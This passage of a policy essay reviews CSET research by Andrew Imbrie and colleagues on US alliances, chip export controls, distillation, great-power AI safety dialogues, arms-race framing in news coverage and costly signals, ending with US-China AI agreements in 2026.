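*Headline or Trend Line?*, the 2021 report that Imbrie wrote with Konaev and others, tested that declaration. CSET found that Chinese and Russian researchers wrote 296 English-language AI papers together from 2010 to 2019, about 2% of Russia's AI papers and less than 0.1% of China's. The annual number grew fourteenfold, but from almost nothing. From 2016 to 2019, investors made 12 AI deals of known value between the two countries, worth $879 million in total. Most of the money went from Russia to China.

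These figures support the view that democracies have better partners, but they also show how closely the United States was working with its rival. American and Chinese researchers wrote roughly 38,000 AI papers together, nearly 129 times as many as Chinese and Russian researchers did. American AI investment in China was already falling by then, from $13 billion in 2017 to $1.3 billion in 2020.

The data end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which left Russia more dependent on China. Papers and private deals also would not reveal secret military work. But the partnership still has limits. According to CEPA's *Beijing and Moscow’s Durable Authoritarian Alignment*, both countries had muted responses to recent American military action in Venezuela and Iran.

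### How AI systems improve the models inside them

Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, argue that compound AI systems, which combine one or more models with other components, are an important source of progress that comparisons between countries miss. Those comparisons usually look at who trains the best models. To build a compound system, a company might connect a chatbot to a search program that finds relevant files and adds them to each question. The chatbot can then answer questions about the company without retraining.

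Sometimes developers build what they learned from the system into the model itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one neural network to suggest moves, another to estimate who was winning, and a search program to look ahead. DeepMind first trained the networks on games between human experts. For AlphaGo Zero in 2017, it merged the two networks into one and stopped using human games. The new program overtook its predecessors after 72 hours of training on four of Google's AI chips, whereas AlphaGo had trained for months and used 48. It then beat AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. Merging the networks was only one of several changes, so it accounts for only part of the improvement.

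Language models developed in a similar way. Researchers found that a model often did better on hard problems if the user asked it to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train its o1 model to reason this way by default. The company also found that o1 did better when it had more time to reason.

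This matters for policy because people outside the biggest laboratories can invent better systems. Schiestle and Imbrie have three recommendations:

- **Protect** the small companies and university groups that do this work, for example by subsidising security tests they can't afford.
- **Diffuse** the means of doing it, by giving more researchers access to models and to the computing power to run them.
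- **Anticipate** where the next advance will come from, by tracking systems as well as models and signing research agreements with allies.

China can do all this too. One of the brief's main examples, OneGen, which combines searching and answering in a single model, came from researchers with Ant Group, a Chinese company. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, announced its R1 reasoning model in November 2024, only two months after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

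### What this means for a strategy built on chips

If clever systems can replace large training runs, controlling chips might seem less useful. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Schiestle and Imbrie cite, suggested that a developer could raise the cost of each answer from $0.01 to $0.15 instead of raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion, and get the same performance. The saving disappears once

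number of answers = $9 billion ÷ $0.14 ≈ 64 billion.

A service that answers two billion questions a day would reach that point in about a month. So a laboratory with few chips can build an impressive model this way but will struggle to serve it to many people. Schiestle and Imbrie conclude that the trend may strengthen the case for chip controls, though they expect some new systems to reduce the computing power that AI needs.

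Tarun Chhabra, a co-author of *Agile Alliances*, went to the White House in 2021 and worked on the October 2022 controls, which restricted advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the controls partly to Chhabra, Buchanan and Matheny, who had overlapped at CSET. When Buchanan told Schneider who was in the small group involved, he did not name Imbrie.

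The administration controlled chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. It negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese over chipmaking equipment, much as *Agile Alliances* had advised. Schneider pointed out that equipment exports to China doubled after the controls began, and that the rules might cover one Chinese factory but not another across the street. Buchanan would have liked to act faster and more aggressively on equipment. China bought machines while the administration was negotiating with allies.

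American policy has since become less consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration exempted 18 close partners from new limits on AI chips but capped sales to most other countries, including Poland, a NATO ally. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, and in December it said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government got 25% of the revenue. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the Biden-era limits may well have encouraged Chinese companies to innovate instead of holding them back, which is close to what Imbrie, Kania and Laskai had feared.

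But the controls also hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which considers the lead fragile because of limits on electricity, permits and political support. Buchanan's own defence of the controls is modest. He told Schneider that a lead in computing power gives the United States time, but is useless if the country doesn't use it.

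China has stayed close in spite of them. In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer still needs chips, but it gets some of the benefit of the other company's expensive training without paying for it.

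OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. The US government issued an advisory about distillation in September 2026. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is uncertain how much of China's progress distillation explains, because developers seldom disclose all their training data.

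*Agile Alliances* did not foresee this route. Its plan for stopping leaks covered visas, students, patents and industrial spies, whereas distillation needs only an account with an AI company, or many under false names. Allies could still help by sharing information about suspicious customers. A ban by American companies alone would have the same weakness as any unilateral control, because a Chinese developer could use a strong model from another country.

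### When allies disagree

The most obvious objection to the programme is that allies want different things. When Imbrie and colleagues surveyed officials, several named industrial competition as an obstacle to working with the United States, and others named its weak privacy protections or its desire to "win" against China. The three who doubted American reliability represented Germany, France and the EU, partners that any democratic coalition would badly want.

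They answer that the United States can work with different groups of allies on different problems. France, for example, could share weather data without agreeing about Chinese investment. They accept that relying on allies creates inefficiencies and requires compromise, and think the United States can manage these difficulties but not eliminate them. Imbrie and Fedasiuk add in *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence* that the real risk is letting the alliances become a "wasting asset".

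This works well for data and research, where a project can continue if one country leaves. It works less well for chips, because a single indispensable supplier can undo the effort. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that countries which sell many of their chips to the United States might be more willing to join controls. By their figures, Taiwan sent 48% of its chip exports to China and 2% to the United States, and South Korea sent 52% and 2%. Taiwan has gone along with the controls anyway, but it relies on American weapons and its factories rely on American machines, so we can learn little about shared values from its cooperation.

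Washington now puts more weight on selling to allies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) urges the United States to become the world's default supplier of AI, from chips to applications, before China can offer a credible alternative. This is easier to organise than ten joint initiatives, and it would help American companies pay for research. But it gives allies a smaller role than *Agile Alliances* did, treating them more as customers than as partners who contribute their own data, researchers and machines. In *Allies and partners* (2026), Scott and Pan still call for coalitions and shared public institutions, though they write that decades-old alliances "are fraying".

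## How can rival powers compete in AI without causing a disaster?

In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (December 2019), Imbrie and Kania warned that the United States, China and Russia might rush to deploy unsafe or untested military AI systems to gain an edge over one another. An accident could then start a conflict that nobody wanted.

In an article for the news site Defense One, Imbrie and Kania gave the example of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could steer itself. Russia aimed to have it in service by 2027. If it got lost and entered another country's waters, the navy that found it would have to guess whether this was a fault or an attack. Bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing might slow the spread of such weapons, but Imbrie and Kania did not want to rely on that.

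### From shared definitions to shared safety methods

They proposed that the three countries start with easy subjects and move on to sensitive ones if the early talks went well:

1. Agree on definitions. The Chinese government's idea of AI safety includes effects on social stability, so two governments could sign the same sentence and mean different things.
2. Review each other's published research and work together on a few uncontroversial topics, such as how to test self-driving vehicles.
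3. Hold Track 2 talks, between people outside government, and Track 1.5 talks, between officials and outside experts. These would cover concrete problems, such as systems that do well in tests and fail in new surroundings.
4. Develop common methods of testing, then add AI to talks between armed forces and to existing dialogues on nuclear and cyber issues.
5. Share some safety methods, such as failsafe mechanisms.

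Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, mentions a Cold War precedent, the Apollo-Soyuz mission, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. He also highlights the suggestion that governments compare how they weigh false alarms against missed threats. A warning system that almost never misses a missile will usually raise more false alarms. A country that doesn't know its rival tolerates false alarms may mistake a routine one for preparations to attack.

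Unofficial talks on military AI had already begun. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, describe three day-long meetings, the first in Beijing in October 2019. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution were among the organisers. People at such meetings don't represent their governments, so they can speak freely but can't commit their governments to anything. Imbrie and Kania complained that no single American office seemed to keep track of these talks, so officials might never hear what the experts had learned.

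They also wanted American participants to raise China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs. This is hard to do while building trust. Leaving the subject out would make the talks easier, but it would ignore one of the main harms AI was already causing.

### Does safety help make a rival more dangerous?

Methods that prevent accidents may also make a rival's weapons work better. Imbrie and Kania acknowledge this dilemma and answer it partly with the example of permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons. Without the right code the weapon won't arm, so a thief or a rogue officer can't use it. During the Cold War the United States offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

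The rest of the history is less encouraging. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that sharing worked with the Soviet Union partly because experts from the two countries already knew each other. The United States had no such ties with China or Pakistan, which made it harder to share locks with them. American officials also feared that better control of its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them closer to launch, which could raise the overall risk.

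The same thing could happen with AI, because

expected accidents = number of uses × chance of failure per use.

Suppose an army uses a system 100 times a year and it fails 2% of the time, causing two accidents. Foreign advice then halves the failure rate to 1%. If the army now trusts the system enough to use it 300 times a year, it will have three accidents a year, as well as a better weapon.

So a lot depends on how far unreliability is holding the rival back. Imbrie and Kania said that judging how much each country cares about reliability when it fields weapons was beyond the scope of their paper, so the dilemma remains open. Imbrie's article on bureaucratic politics, from the same year, offers some reason for optimism. If China's army is slow to adopt AI mainly because of entrenched interests, a more reliable system won't spread through it much faster, and safety help will mostly prevent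 accidents.

Locks are also an unusually easy case, because a lock does nothing to make a bomb more powerful. AI safety methods often do improve the system. RAND gives three examples:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values.
- A test of whether a model can help with hacking can also serve to train it to hack.
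- Research into how models work inside has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and talk about risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities call for extra caution. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. One objection is that Chinese researchers will discover most of the technical methods anyway. RAND replies that a lead of a few months could still matter if progress speeds up.

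*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is a little more hopeful about technical work. It finds that research on verification, or ways to check that the other side is keeping to an agreement, may be suitable for rivals to do together. This seems right, because a method for checking compliance improves a weapon less than a method for making the weapon reliable. By this reasoning, the last of Imbrie and Kania's steps needs splitting up. A switch that disables a lost drone is much like a permissive action link, but they also mention "supervisory algorithms", and one that stopped a drone from attacking the wrong target would make it a better weapon.

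Even conversation can reveal sensitive information. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes between spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems and revealing how capable one's own systems are. An American expert who explains in detail why a certain test worries her could do both.

### Do newspapers describe AI as an arms race?

Imbrie and Kania thought talk of an "AI arms race" could add to the danger. Leaders who believe they are in a race may spend less on safety and assume the worst about the other side. Imbrie, Dunham, Gelles and Aiken tried to measure how common arms-race language was.

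*Mainframes* (2020) examines more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*. It identifies those that use a "competition" frame, which presents AI as a race between two or more actors, and records whether each writer used the frame to explain events, call for change or criticise the frame itself. According to CSET's summary, writers most often used it to explain events. In the United States, those who used it to call for change came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon. The number of articles with the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

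For *Contending Frames* (2021), a much broader study, the same four researchers searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, of which only 3,207, or 2.6%, used one of four frames.

| Frame | What it predicts or describes | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries, companies or others | 1,702 |
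| World Without Work | AI replaces human workers | 688 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creates enormous wealth | 670 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons choose their own targets | 480 |

Competition was the most common frame in coverage of AI. CSET suggests that foreign-policy writers adopted harder language between 2012 and 2015 and that this may have encouraged the general press to see AI as a contest. It also warns that such coverage could undermine cooperation on testing and safety.

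The counts are weak evidence for this because they include business rivalry as well as geopolitics. The search matched "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "competition". AI companies made up 36% of the organisations named in articles with the Competition frame, and foreign governments only 1.4%. An article about Google and Amazon competing for customers is not evidence of whether the United States and China will skimp on safety.

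Much of the material wasn't journalism either. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses of the Competition frame, about 30%, so the count is a poor measure of what journalists thought. But press releases didn't create the frame's popularity. These services published about 43% of all the articles on AI, so the frame was less common in press releases than in other articles. Without the press releases, its share of AI articles would rise from about 1.4% to about 1.7%.

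The search also missed some relevant articles. CSET checked a sample of 250 articles and found "only six" that arguably should have counted, but because the frames are so rare, even a low miss rate matters. If the sample came from the articles without a frame and the same rate held for all of them, the search missed about 2,900, nearly as many as it found. The sample is too small for a precise figure. The database also left out *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

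Arms-race language could still do harm, since a few speeches by powerful people could matter more than thousands of articles. But neither study tested whether such language changes what governments do, and more than 95% of articles used none of the four frames, which suggests that most readers didn't often read about an arms race.

### Costly signals

If rivals assume the worst about each other, a promise to be careful won't reassure them much. In October 2023 Imbrie, Daniels and Toner took up this problem in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*. They recommend costly signals, which are statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. The price can be political, reputational or financial. CSET sets out four types:

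- **Tying hands** means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a company's commitment to test its models.
- **Sunk costs** come at the start, as when a government builds expensive facilities for testing AI.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, for example when a country agrees to keep accounting for the AI chips in its data centres.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time. A company might spend money on models whose reasoning is easier to interpret, then benefit because customers trust them more.

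The logic is easiest to see with a public promise. A dishonest sender gains something, *b*, from being believed. It faces a penalty, *p*, if others catch it breaking the promise, and they catch it with probability *q*. Bluffing is a bad bet only if

*q* × *p* > *b*.

A promise is therefore weak if nobody can check it, however serious the penalty for breaking it. Sunk costs work differently, because the money is gone whether or not the sender keeps its word. They are informative only if a bluffer would not have spent the money. The paper's definition includes a penalty for backing down, so it fits tied hands better than sunk costs.

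Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply these ideas to three cases: military AI and autonomous weapons, the "democratic way of AI", and how companies release large language models. In the second case, American promises about rights show commitment, but they may alienate partners who don't share those values and may expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

In the third case they compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They gave OpenAI some credit for publishing a long account of GPT-4's faults, but thought the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it by setting off a rush among competitors. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar one. They took this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to give up business to avoid encouraging a race, and classed it as an installment cost. The example is reasonable, though a delay can reassure competitors only if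 they know about it.

### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when the paper came out. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI's safety work and praised a competitor's. She defended it as academic research. Altman told colleagues that the paper could hurt OpenAI while American regulators were investigating the company, and senior figures there discussed whether she should leave the board.

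The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to quit, and Toner left the board. In 2024 she said Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out over the paper. But she also described a longer loss of trust, and a law firm's review for OpenAI likewise blamed a breakdown in trust. The paper was therefore part of the quarrel, but not the cause of the dismissal. The main news reports gave Imbrie no part in the dispute.

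### US-China talks in late 2026

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the US and Chinese governments had held one round of talks on AI and agreed to limit its use in controlling nuclear weapons. Roytburg (2026) reported a "first" AI dialogue in September 2026 in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, but given the earlier talks, it was the first only under Trump.

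Trump and Xi met in Washington that month. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, continue the dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu found that the Chinese statement gave few details.

The two sides have still not fully completed the first of Imbrie and Kania's steps. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text announces a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text announces a dialogue on AI. The difference is probably harmless here, but "super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, and a warning channel works only if both sides agree on what counts as an incident.

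In November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. By RAND's reasoning, this is one of the riskier subjects to discuss, because a good test for dangerous abilities can also help train models to have them. He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, which is a safer subject.

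After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope of the agreement unclear. He spoke once of "any military decisions" and once only of launching a major operation. The first wording would seem to rule out a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, while the second might allow a drone to choose its own targets as long as a person had ordered the operation.

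The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Distrust may keep the talks from going much further. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* suggests that China may see ambitious proposals, such as declaring its computing power or pausing training, as covert attempts to contain it. China would then be reluctant to offer the transparency that could make its promises believable.

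### Do recent promises pass the test?

The Shenzhen pledge is weak because neither government has published a text that would show when the other had broken it, and an outsider can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose a target. In the terms above, *q* is close to zero. The penalty also looks small, at least for Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

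But a promise that requires no sacrifice can still be useful if both sides want to keep it. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a malfunction to start a war. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis required them only to want urgent messages to get through, not to trust each other in general. The new AI channel could work the same way. Its first real test will be whether a government uses it to report an embarrassing accident, since that would mean revealing a weakness.

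Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. This signalled competition, and it was a costlier signal than the pledge because American companies lose sales. *Decoding Intentions* warns that several signals sent at once can contradict each other. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the United States was serious about restricting chips but had made the pledge only out of politeness.

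The American government also sends a mixed message through its rules for its own companies. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. Three days after the order, a directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. The directive makes restraint more expensive for companies, and therefore more believable.

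Anthropic came closer to passing in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company instead gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up sales for as long as it kept the model back, which is an installment cost, and outsiders could easily see whether it had kept its word. But it also had selfish reasons for caution. A wave of hacking with its model could have brought lawsuits and regulation, and announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is good advertising. The decision is evidence that Anthropic will accept some cost for safety, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's limited release of its GPT-5.6 models that summer is weaker evidence of its intentions, because it reportedly came at the government's request.
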